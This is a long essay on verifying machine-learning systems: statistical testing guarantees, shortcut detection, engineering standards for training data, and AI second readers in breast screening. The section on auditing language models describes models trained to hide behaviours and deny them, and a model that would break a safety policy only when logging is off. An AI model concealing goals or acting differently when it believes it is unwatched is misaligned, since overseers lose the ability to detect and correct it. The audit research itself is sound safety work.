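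Because the violations are squared, an error of 0.1 can hide large violations. Suppose a model meets all its training requirements but exceeds the threshold by 0.3 on every requirement in the wider population, for example by missing 35% of cases where the hospital allowed 5%. The gap is then only 0.09, so the test could return an estimate of zero. Reducing the error to 0.01 by the same method would take 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a method for which the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they prove that no method can do better in general.

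They also offer a test that takes less work but only accepts or rejects a model. The tester draws a set of requirements, and the model has to pass every one. With 60 requirements and 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples, a model whose true loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 10% of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. A good model can still fail by chance, especially if its true loss is close to some of the thresholds.

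The model must stay fixed in both tests. If the team uses the failures to improve the model and then tests it on the same requirements, the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantees also cover only the population of requirements from which the tester samples, and somebody has to choose that population. If a hospital lists 40 requirements, drawing from the list 3,506 times will not test a 41st that the hospital left out. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate requirements in large numbers, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test. If every generated requirement compared the classifier with radiologists' labels, a classifier that missed the same 20 faint tumours as the radiologists could pass every test. Thousands of near-duplicate requirements wouldn't help either, because the theorem's guarantee depends on the number of draws and not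 on how much of the intent they cover.

In an earlier paper, *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) assumed that a person could recognise from a record of events whether they served human interests. They gave an example where this might fail. A chatbot trained to make people happy might do so by gradually making them less intelligent, and people might not notice for a generation. Under the newer approach, testers wouldn't need one observer who can recognise every harm, but somebody would still have to think to include a requirement about intelligence.

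### Looking for the model's reasons

Looking at how a model reaches its answers might reveal a fault that nobody had thought to test for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by giving models known shortcuts. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the youngest children and trained a model to estimate bone age. They then added the tag to X-rays the model had placed in other age groups, and counted the model as relying on the tag if it moved more than 85% of them to the youngest group. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as shortcuts, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

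The researchers tried three kinds of explanation. Saliency maps, which DeGrave and colleagues had also used, highlight important pixels. Concept methods measure how much an answer depends on an idea the user names, such as "hospital tag". Training-point methods list the training images that most influenced the answer.

When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that had it, the maps highlighted it. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag for models that ignored it, a false alarm. When the researchers looked only at images without the tag, as someone who didn't know about it might, none of the methods reliably revealed the problem. Blurring was hard to detect even when they knew what to look for.

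They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who didn't know about the shortcut, the median rating of a flawed model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who knew about the shortcut, only those using the concept method gave a median rating below 3. The participants weren't radiologists. A radiologist might notice more on an X-ray, but might also have no reason to worry about a hospital tag.

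*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Even so, auditors often start with a particular shortcut in mind. For example, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an AI auditor that examines which parts of an X-ray activate a classifier's internal features, and one version of its instructions includes the hint that the classifier may be detecting chest drains.

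### Auditing language models for hidden behaviour

An auditor can question a language model, but the model may not describe itself truthfully. For *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. An AI auditor that wasn't told the behaviour could hold long conversations with a model before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

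The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with conversation alone. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another AI model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. Tools with access to the audited model's internal activity helped in some cases, but on average did worse than the best tools without that access.

Models that learned the hidden behaviour from written descriptions were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples. Averaged across the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from descriptions, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from examples and had also received stronger training against confessing. This is discouraging for data-first systems, which learn from examples. However, the researchers planted each behaviour deliberately, and an unintended one could be easier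 or harder to find.

The auditor sometimes had the evidence but misread it. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and a summary described this directly, but the auditor mistook the enthusiasm for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easier than thinking of the right one.

An auditor who knows where to look can learn a lot from a model's internal features. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to promote a fictional dessert brand, then compared internal activity on prompts that triggered the promotion with activity on ordinary prompts. The features that stood out responded to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". But the researchers needed some knowledge of the hidden objective to choose the prompts.

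Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules about ten pieces of information. Some learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and some learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others, with or without a tool for inspecting the model.

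When the model's explanations were truthful, asking it worked at least as well as any tool. When they were false or absent, the best tools, which estimate how much each piece of information affects the answer, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit. The rules were simple, depending on at most four of the ten pieces of information, so there is little reason to expect the tools to do better on complicated ones.

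Changing the input and running the model again can give clearer evidence than inspecting its internal activity. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would this change your answer?* to study unexpected behaviour by language models on ordinary prompts. Gemma 3, for example, misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although it could return numbers above "max". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had caused the misreading.

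The researchers then tested whether three tools for reading internal activity helped another AI model predict the effects of such edits, and none did. The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but almost never stated that one caused the other. A tester with access to the model would normally just try the edit, which shows the effect directly, but as with the chest drain, the tester first has to think of the right edit.

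### When the model recognises the test

Recent language models often detect that they are being tested, which weakens the evidence from their behaviour. In one of Zhong and colleagues' scenarios, a model decides whether to break a safety policy. Their example of a hidden rule is to break it when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high. A model with this rule would follow the policy whenever it inferred that logging was on.

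Adding more test cases of the same kind wouldn't solve this. The Aligned-PAC guarantees assume that the test examples come from the distribution the requirement covers. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, the examples differ from that distribution in a way that affects its behaviour. In value alignment verification, a model's answers about its preferences may not match its behaviour outside the test. Tests based on ordinary use are probably harder to recognise than invented scenarios, and Karvonen and colleagues took most of their prompts from real conversations with users.

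## Engineering standards when training data replaces the written requirement

Testing a finished model catches only the faults that somebody thought to look for. Safety engineers start much earlier. They write down what the whole system must do, break it into smaller requirements, and record how each one follows from the one above. For a hospital pump that delivers a drug, the chain might look like this:

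1. **System requirement:** the pump must never give a patient more than the prescribed dose.
2. **High-level software requirement:** the software must stop the motor when the delivered volume reaches the prescribed volume.
3. **Low-level software requirement:** every 10 milliseconds, compare the two volumes, and switch the motor off if the first is not smaller than the second.
4. **Code and test:** a programmer writes the comparison, and a tester checks it against the low-level requirement.

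The record of these links is called traceability, and it can be followed in both directions. Someone reading the code can find out why a line exists, and someone reading the system requirement can find every test related to it. A reviewer can also compare neighbouring levels, for example by asking whether signals from two wheel switches really mean that an aircraft is "on the ground".

For the X-ray classifier, the chain breaks after the second level. Engineers can write "label each image 'pneumonia' or 'normal'", but nobody can write the low-level rule for choosing the label. The trained network contains millions of adjustable numbers, and no reviewer can point to the ones that implement a particular requirement.

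### Training data as a low-level requirement

Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, work out how much of the old method survives. They start from the "4+1" principles, which Hawkins, Habli and Kelly distilled from existing software safety standards in 2013, and judge which ones current practice can satisfy for machine learning:

| Principle | Can current practice satisfy it? |
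|---|---|
| 1. Identify the safety requirements of the whole system | Yes |
| 2. Keep their intent while breaking them down | Not adequately, because nobody can write the exact behaviour as low-level requirements |
| 3. Show that the software satisfies them | Not adequately, because verification can't assure the exact behaviour |
| 4. Find and control dangerous behaviour that the software introduces | Not adequately, because engineers can't predict the behaviour well enough |
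| 4+1. Have as much confidence in the software as its share of the risk demands | Yes |

The last "yes" is puzzling, since most of that confidence would have to come from principles 2 to 4. Perhaps they mean only that a team can work out how much confidence it needs. They add that a conventional program could monitor and overrule the learned one, but this might cancel the benefit of using machine learning.

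Banks and Ashmore propose treating the training data as an abstract form of the low-level requirements, because the data largely determines what the software does. DO-178C, a software safety standard for aircraft, sets checks on low-level requirements for properties such as accuracy and traceability to the high-level requirements. They translate these checks into nine areas where a team needs confidence in its data.

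Their fictional example is a drone that must detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip, where wheel switches wouldn't work. The high-level requirement is to classify the drone's status as in the air, on approach, landing or landed, using its acceleration, height and airspeed. The data come from recordings of a light aircraft landing on various surfaces and in various weather, and software generates more data from those recordings.

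| The data must | In the drone example |
|---|---|
| Relate to the intent of the high-level requirement | Examine unusual landings, and know the drone and the data generator well enough to trust the synthetic ones |
| Be free of bias | Recordings cover only some weather, and generating more data from them can amplify the gap |
| Be sufficient | Find the conditions with few landings, and perhaps restrict flights in them until there is more data |
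| Be correct in form and meaning | Check the ranges of values, and look for tampering |
| Cover faults as well as normal operation | Include landings where the altimeter wrongly reads 100 feet |
| Be self-consistent | Investigate landings whose readings look like flight |
| Conform to standards, suit the drone's computer and be verifiable | Mostly as for ordinary software, although direct verification may be impossible |

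Self-consistency can be hard to achieve because different situations can produce the same sensor readings. In a very smooth landing on a wet strip, stray reflections could make the laser altimeter read too high while the accelerometers register almost nothing. The readings would look like flight, but the correct label would be "landing". Suppose the same readings occur 100 times in the data, 90 times in flight and 10 times during a landing. A program that gives one answer for each set of readings will get at least 10 of these cases wrong, however much data of this kind it learns from. Banks and Ashmore suggest that the team may have to add another sensor.

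Radiology has similar contradictions, because a diagnosis of pneumonia can depend on information that isn't in the X-ray. Searching for near-identical images with different labels could help find these cases, and the hospital could then supply the missing information or require less of the classifier.

The first area, which concerns intent, transfers less well. Banks and Ashmore call it straightforward for recorded landings, and it is, because anyone standing beside the strip can see whether the aircraft is on the ground. A radiologist's label is harder to check because it is a judgement about something inside the patient. Intent is therefore the hardest area to check for the hospital, although it is the easiest for the drone, and the paper's example offers little help with it.

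### Test data as the requirement

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, instead treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as part of the design, meaning the engineers' attempt to meet that specification. The customer and the developer should agree on the test data at the start. Developers usually just hold out part of the data they have already collected, which may not resemble the cases the system will handle in use.

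Their example, for a program that tells pedestrians from vehicles, specifies both the mix of conditions and the performance needed in each:

| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians identified correctly | Vehicles identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

If pedestrians are spread across the conditions in the same proportions, these targets average 88% for pedestrians. A program could reach that average by identifying 93% of pedestrians in the first three conditions and only 43% on rainy nights, but it would miss the separate target for rainy nights.

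This scheme is attractive for the X-ray classifier because the two sets of data can come from different places. A hospital could train on cheap labels from radiologists' reports and write its requirement as a smaller test set labelled from biopsies and later follow-up. A classifier that had learned to miss the same 20 tumours as the radiologists would then fail on those cases. But Kuwajima and colleagues' example specifies only the conditions and the error rates, not who should label the test images or how, so a test set labelled by the same radiologists would fit the scheme equally well.

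Even an apparently simple label can fail to express what was intended. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by specialists from companies including Airbus, Renault and Thales, gives the example of "pedestrian". The dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs. Using "person" instead fixes that, but the dictionary defines a person as a human, which doesn't help anyone recognise one in an image. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues conclude that the dataset has to count as part of the specification and meet the same standards of correctness and completeness.

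People may label the same data differently on different occasions. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first.

### What AMLAS requires

The most detailed method in this area is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Its six stages run alongside development and produce a safety case, the kind of documented argument that the new driving rules rely on. The method begins with safety requirements for the whole system. For cancer screening, the team must also document the clinical pathway and whether a clinician will independently check the output.

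In the second stage, the team turns those requirements into ones a model can meet. Hawkins and colleagues warn of a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from the model's output and what they manage to write down. The gap appears in their own example, where a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it, in their correct positions. The model's version of this requirement is that every box it draws must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian. A model that drew no boxes would satisfy that rule, much as a thrust reverser that never deployed would have satisfied the rule at Warsaw.

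Hawkins and colleagues add other requirements, including one for detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, which such a model would fail. They also require the team to check that the written requirements match the intent of the system requirements. Experts can review them, or the team can simulate a system that obeys them exactly and see what happens. Simulation seems better for catching a rule like the one about boxes, because a reviewer may read the intended meaning into it.

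The third stage covers the data, for which the team must write requirements of four kinds:

- **Relevance:** for example, X-rays must be representative of those from the types of machine that UK hospitals use.
- **Completeness:** the data must cover the variation the system will meet. With 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations, and the team must identify the missing ones and explain why the gaps are acceptable.
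- **Accuracy:** this includes the labels. In one study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, three eye specialists first labelled images by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors against the second set of labels.
- **Balance:** they criticise a DeepMind model for predicting kidney injury because 93.6% of the patients in its data were men.

The team must then explain in writing why data that meets these requirements would preserve the intent of the safety requirements. A separate group collects verification data designed to break the model and keeps the details from the developers. Even so, Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone can't guarantee a safe model.

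For labels, AMLAS suggests evidence such as agreement between at least three people, expert checks on a sample, and varied sources of data. As with panels of radiologists, agreement won't reveal an error that everyone shares. A hospital using AMLAS could set a stricter accuracy requirement, such as counting an image as "normal" only if the patient was still free of disease a year later, but AMLAS doesn't require this.

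### What two manufacturers were doing

*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS with the practice of two healthcare manufacturers, using three one-hour workshops with each. One made software to read mammograms alongside a radiologist, and the other made software to predict which patients were likely to need unplanned hospital care.

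Both manufacturers accepted the idea of starting from the safety of the whole system, but neither explicitly derived the model's requirements from the system's. They mostly inferred safety from performance scores. The second manufacturer, for example, aimed for an AUC above 0.80 and no missed cases of extreme events such as death. The first said that "if the model is more accurate with its binary decision it is safer", though it added that overall safety involved more than scores.

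Neither team set explicit safety requirements for its data in AMLAS's four categories. Both used partner healthcare organisations' records, which tend to leave out people who don't attend. Intent gets lost between levels when a team receives a partner's records first and has no written statement of what they should have contained.

The review's authors include staff of two health technology companies and a co-author of AMLAS, so it isn't independent, and two companies can't represent an industry. The reviewers concluded that the method suits healthcare but needs extra guidance, including on when to involve clinicians. Hawkins, who led the work on AMLAS, wrote with Shahbeigi three years later that the method still lacked detailed guidance on how to write good requirements for a model, assess them and demonstrate their traceability.

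### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Aviation guidance is the most explicit about requirements. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Under this guidance, a company seeking approval should write requirements for its data, including how relevant the data must be to the intended use and how people should annotate it. The company should then validate those requirements and check that the labels satisfy them.

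This nearly requires the labels to serve their purpose, but the concept paper explains relevance to the intended use as "completeness and representativeness", which concerns the cases the data covers. The company also writes the annotation requirements itself, so under an equivalent rule for hospitals, a team could require only that two radiologists agree on every label.

The guidance is still developing. EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in a notice that responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. In a paper for a conference that September, EASA (2026) acknowledged that requirements passed down from level to level may not fully describe learned behaviour, and suggested that authorities ask applicants how they selected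 and labelled their data. Industry is writing its own aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026.

The AI Act itself may come closest to addressing the question about labels. Article 10 covers how providers of high-risk systems collect and label data, including how they formulate assumptions about what the data should measure and represent. For the X-ray archive, one such assumption is that "normal" means the patient has no disease needing treatment. Having to write that down would give a provider a reason to check it. The article also requires data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. A regulator could argue that an archive with 20 missed tumours falls short, but the article doesn't prescribe a test that would find them. The Act entered into force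 in August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases.

ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification on AI and safety in road vehicles, gives datasets their own life cycle, with separate steps for verification and validation. Validation could reveal that labelling instructions were wrong even if they were applied correctly. Adoption is voluntary for carmakers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is, and describe who annotated the data. That would expose a panel's weaknesses, but describing a reference standard doesn't show that it serves patients. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the document as a draft in May 2026, and an FDA list of planned work put it on the "B-list" of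 guidance to finalise.

The FDA finalised guidance in August 2025 on plans for changing AI-enabled devices after approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the guidance's recommendations as non-binding. A manufacturer with an approved plan can make the planned changes without a new application for each, provided the device stays safe and effective. These plans include performance requirements, but the requirements could still measure only agreement with radiologists.

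These documents increasingly cover where labels came from, who made them and whether they are accurate. EASA's second issue, Article 10 and the FDA's draft all give an assessor grounds to ask whether the labels serve the intended purpose, but none sets out a specific test for deciding this.

### Tracing failures back to a goal

Standards mostly work down from a requirement to the data. REAL, a framework by Bennaceur and colleagues, also works up from a failure. The team draws a diagram with a goal at the top, such as pedestrians crossing safely. Below it are the smaller goals that support it, such as detecting pedestrians and braking, and assumptions, such as pedestrians being visible. When the car fails in a simulated scene, the team first checks whether the car should handle that scene, then identifies the obstacle that blocked the goal and chooses a remedy.

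In the simulated braking system described earlier, one obstacle was that children look small to the camera. The researchers tried several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detection model | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking persisted at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians | Collisions in scenes that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
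| Brief retraining on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Partial braking at 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 in 25 runs |

The larger model is the most instructive case because it scored better on the usual measure but still failed the goal. The researchers attribute the failure to processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. The delay is unlikely to explain the failure by itself, since a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra time. The researchers also don't report how often the car braked unnecessarily after the last change, although smooth braking was one of their goals.

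The fixes are standard techniques, and Bennaceur and colleagues say the results don't isolate the effect of the framework. They didn't compare it with another process or involve any real stakeholders, so they themselves supplied the goals that everything else depended on.

For a hospital, the top goal would be that patients with lung disease get treatment in time. If a patient returned with a tumour after a "normal" reading, that would count as a failure, even if the classifier had matched the radiologist's label. The team could trace the failure to the label and change how it labels images. But it would have to follow patients for months or years to find such failures, whereas the car's engineers could produce theirs in a simulator overnight.

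### Whether the documents create confidence or only record it

A hospital team could complete every document described above for a classifier that misses the 20 tumours. The team would write that the classifier must detect lung disease, that two radiologists must agree on each label, and that an expert had judged this sufficient. Each entry would trace to the one above it. But if the expert had the same blind spot as the radiologists, the file would show only that everyone was confident, which is not a good reason to trust the classifier.

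Paperwork also takes time from other work. One manufacturer in Laher and colleagues' study said that engineers want to deploy models and may regard safety as an extra task, and asked for the least time-consuming form of communication. The participants thought software should keep most of the logs. That would save effort, but an automatic log of what changed doesn't require anyone to think about why.

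The objection is weaker where a document can change a decision. A team that lists the weather in its drone recordings may find no landings in snow and so forbid flights in snow. A requirement for balance would make it hard to overlook that a data set is 93.6% male. A model can fail on hidden verification data however persuasive the rest of the file is. A justification is unlikely to change a decision if the people who wrote the data requirements also write and approve it.

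For the X-ray classifier, a useful entry would be a prediction that could turn out false, such as "of 1,000 patients labelled 'normal', no more than two will have a treatable tumour diagnosed within a year". Somebody would then have to follow the patients and count these diagnoses. It is still unknown whether teams that keep such records build safer systems than teams that don't, because neither the review of AMLAS nor the demonstration of REAL compared the two.

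## Breast screening when software replaces a human reader

Breast screening programmes already collect the kind of data that would test a hospital's X-ray classifier. They count interval cancers, which are cancers that develop after a normal-looking mammogram (breast X-ray) and before the woman's next appointment. Several countries have also tried replacing one of the two people who read each mammogram with software, so there is evidence both on what that person was doing and on what happens to patients afterwards.

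### How double reading works

The UK invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, describe how the readers reach a decision:

1. A first reader, who may be a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, looks at four images and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.
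2. A second reader makes the same decision.
3. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where other readers settle it. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall.
4. A recalled woman has further imaging and perhaps a biopsy. Everyone else waits for the next invitation.

Germany has a similar process. If either reader finds a case suspicious, it goes to a meeting of both readers and a head radiologist. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for 12 German sites. Of every 1,000 women screened, about 118 had their cases sent to a meeting, and 42 of those were recalled. About 10 had a biopsy, and 6 had cancer.

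On paper, the second reader supplies one yes-or-no answer per woman, and a program can do that too.

### What the second reader also did

Readers compare each mammogram with earlier ones, as the radiologists at the US hospital did. A lump that looks suspicious on one image is less worrying if it hasn't changed in three years. The Google software that Warren and colleagues tested doesn't use earlier images.

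Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran the same software on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five UK services. Among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images, the software flagged 7.1% and the first human reader flagged 11.8%, yet the software found at least as many cancers. Among women who had attended before, it flagged more than the readers did. We would expect this pattern if earlier images help readers dismiss false alarms, although the two groups of women also differ in other ways. The German software does use earlier images when they are available, so developers can add this part of the reader's job once somebody has noticed it.

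Readers also adjust to how their decisions will be reviewed. One of the two London centres in Warren and colleagues' study arbitrates only disagreements, and its readers between them flagged 6.4% of healthy women. The other arbitrates every proposed recall, and its readers flagged 11.2%, presumably because they knew that someone would check each one. After arbitration, both centres recalled about 3.5% of healthy women.

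The software performed much the same at both centres. Using it as the second reader raised arbitrations by 22% at the centre that reviews every recall, but by 142% at the centre that reviews only disagreements. The researchers estimate it would still save 36% to 44% of total reading time. But some services allow radiographers to read mammograms but not arbitrate, so the extra work may fall on the people who are hardest to replace.

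A clinic can see only a limited number of recalled women each week. Kelly and colleagues ran the software silently alongside normal screening at 12 London sites across two services, with a threshold based on images from 2016. The software flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team made the threshold stricter, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

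A reader who sees the clinic filling up can start to call back fewer women with borderline mammograms, whereas software keeps the same threshold until somebody changes it. Readers may not be right to do this, because a borderline mammogram is just as likely to show cancer in a busy week.

What readers know about each other is harder to measure. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) mention in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that the Aberdeen centre they studied pairs inexperienced readers with experienced ones. At four of Kelly and colleagues' five services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. A reader who knows that a colleague tends to miss faint specks of calcium can look harder for them. A program that reads every mammogram in isolation can't do this. None of these studies counted the cancers caught this way,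 so the loss may be small.

Some gaps were more mundane. The NHS screening computer system requires a reason for every recall, and Google's software doesn't provide one. The software also couldn't process images from women who had implants or didn't have exactly four images, so 8.7% of the women in Warren and colleagues' study would still have needed two human readers. In Aberdeen, which used different software, images from 29% of women never reached the software because an old coding error ended a mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity.

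### Whether the software gives a second opinion

Double reading finds more cancers only when the second reader catches cancers the first one missed. If each reader misses 20 cancers out of 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, the second reader will flag 16 of the 20 the first reader missed, while a program that copied the first reader exactly would flag none.

Developers don't usually train a program on one person's decisions, but a weaker version of this problem is hard to avoid. Even labels based on biopsies depend on readers, because a woman without symptoms normally has a biopsy only if a reader recalled her. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025), a test of one program, counts an examination as positive if a reader found it abnormal and a biopsy then confirmed cancer. It puts interval cancers in a separate class because some are visible on the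 earlier images and others aren't. This is reasonable for scoring, but a program trained only on the positive examinations would learn the appearance of cancers that radiologists notice.

An upgrade to another commercial program shows how this could happen. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% before. The upgrade improved the program on cancers that readers already catch but not on those they miss. Some of the missed cancers may have been invisible, which would limit any program.

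Still, the programs don't just copy human readers. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, one reader and the software together flagged 231 cancers that a pair of readers had missed, and missed 40 that the pair had flagged.

Arbitration can throw this advantage away. Warren and colleagues had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases in pairs, using old mammograms from women whose later history the researchers knew. The table gives the share of cancers flagged before arbitration and recalled after it:

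| When the cancer came to light | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and software, before | Person and software, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The readers overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer or were diagnosed with it within 39 months. In 80 of these cases, the original screening had also missed the cancer. About three quarters of the 93 had earlier images, compared with half of all cases that went to arbitration with the software as second reader. The arbitrators may have seen no change since the last mammogram and concluded that nothing was wrong.

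The arbitrators also had good reasons to distrust the software. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the software had marked only the wrong place. A score based only on "recall" or "don't recall" would count those 36 as successes, even though the software had flagged the right women on the wrong evidence. The arbitrators also correctly overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged. The software did offer a different opinion from the human readers, but so many of its warnings were wrong that the arbitrators discarded most of the correct ones along with most of the wrong ones.

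### From the 2021 review to the trials

In 2021, Freeman and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of software for reading mammograms in the *BMJ*, covering 131,822 women. None of the studies had measured the software's accuracy prospectively in a working screening programme. Three compared software with the radiologists' original decisions, using records from 79,910 women. Of the 36 AI systems in those three studies, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than the consensus of two or more. In five smaller laboratory studies, the software was more accurate than a single radiologist, but the reviewers judged these studies to be at high risk of bias. They concluded that the software wasn't specific enough to replace double reading.

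Studies of old images have a built-in difficulty. If the software flags a woman whom the readers sent home, nobody examined her further at the time, so researchers can't tell a false alarm from a missed cancer without years of follow-up. Prospective studies can act on the software's warning and find out. Three of them have since reported results:

| | MASAI (Sweden) | PRAIM (Germany) | GEMINI (Aberdeen) |
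|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational; radiologists chose when to use the software | Normal double reading, then a check of anything only the software had flagged |
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 | 10,889 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without software | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7, after adjustment | 10.7 and 9.7 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000, with and without software | 1.55 and 1.76 | Follow-up planned | Follow-up planned |

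In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper from July 2026, puts the reduction in reading work at 44%.

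The trial mainly tested whether this saving would lead to more missed cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, aimed to rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The rate with software was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out a rise of that size but didn't establish that interval cancers had fallen.

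PRAIM's results call for more caution because of an unwritten work practice. Radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to use the viewer that displayed the AI's results. Some used it for mammograms the software had already tagged "normal" and switched to their old viewer for the rest. The new viewer couldn't at first zoom all four images together, and notes made in different viewers were awkward to display at the consensus meeting. Because of this switching, the harder cases, with more cancers among them, tended to end up in the control group.

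The researchers had not planned for this and had to change their analysis. Before adjustment, the groups had 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000, so most of the final difference comes from the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues support the adjustment with several checks, including a placebo analysis that found almost no difference where there should have been none. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

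In November 2026, England started a much larger trial called EDITH. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

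### Interval cancers as a test of intent

Counting interval cancers would reveal many of the tumours that a classifier and the radiologists had both missed, because tumours can grow and cause symptoms however the mammogram was labelled. Preventing interval cancers is also close to the purpose of screening because, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, they tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening.

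Finding more cancers at screening is weaker evidence. In MASAI, sensitivity was

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%, with the software and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76), or about 74%, without it. If the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 had all been ones that would never have caused symptoms, and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%, so most of the improvement could have appeared without helping any patient.

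Detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. The next screening might have found many of the other extra cancers, in which case the women gained earlier treatment. Others may never have needed treatment, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the expert panel takes as a sign of real benefit. This is encouraging, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused trouble can also be small and confined to the breast.

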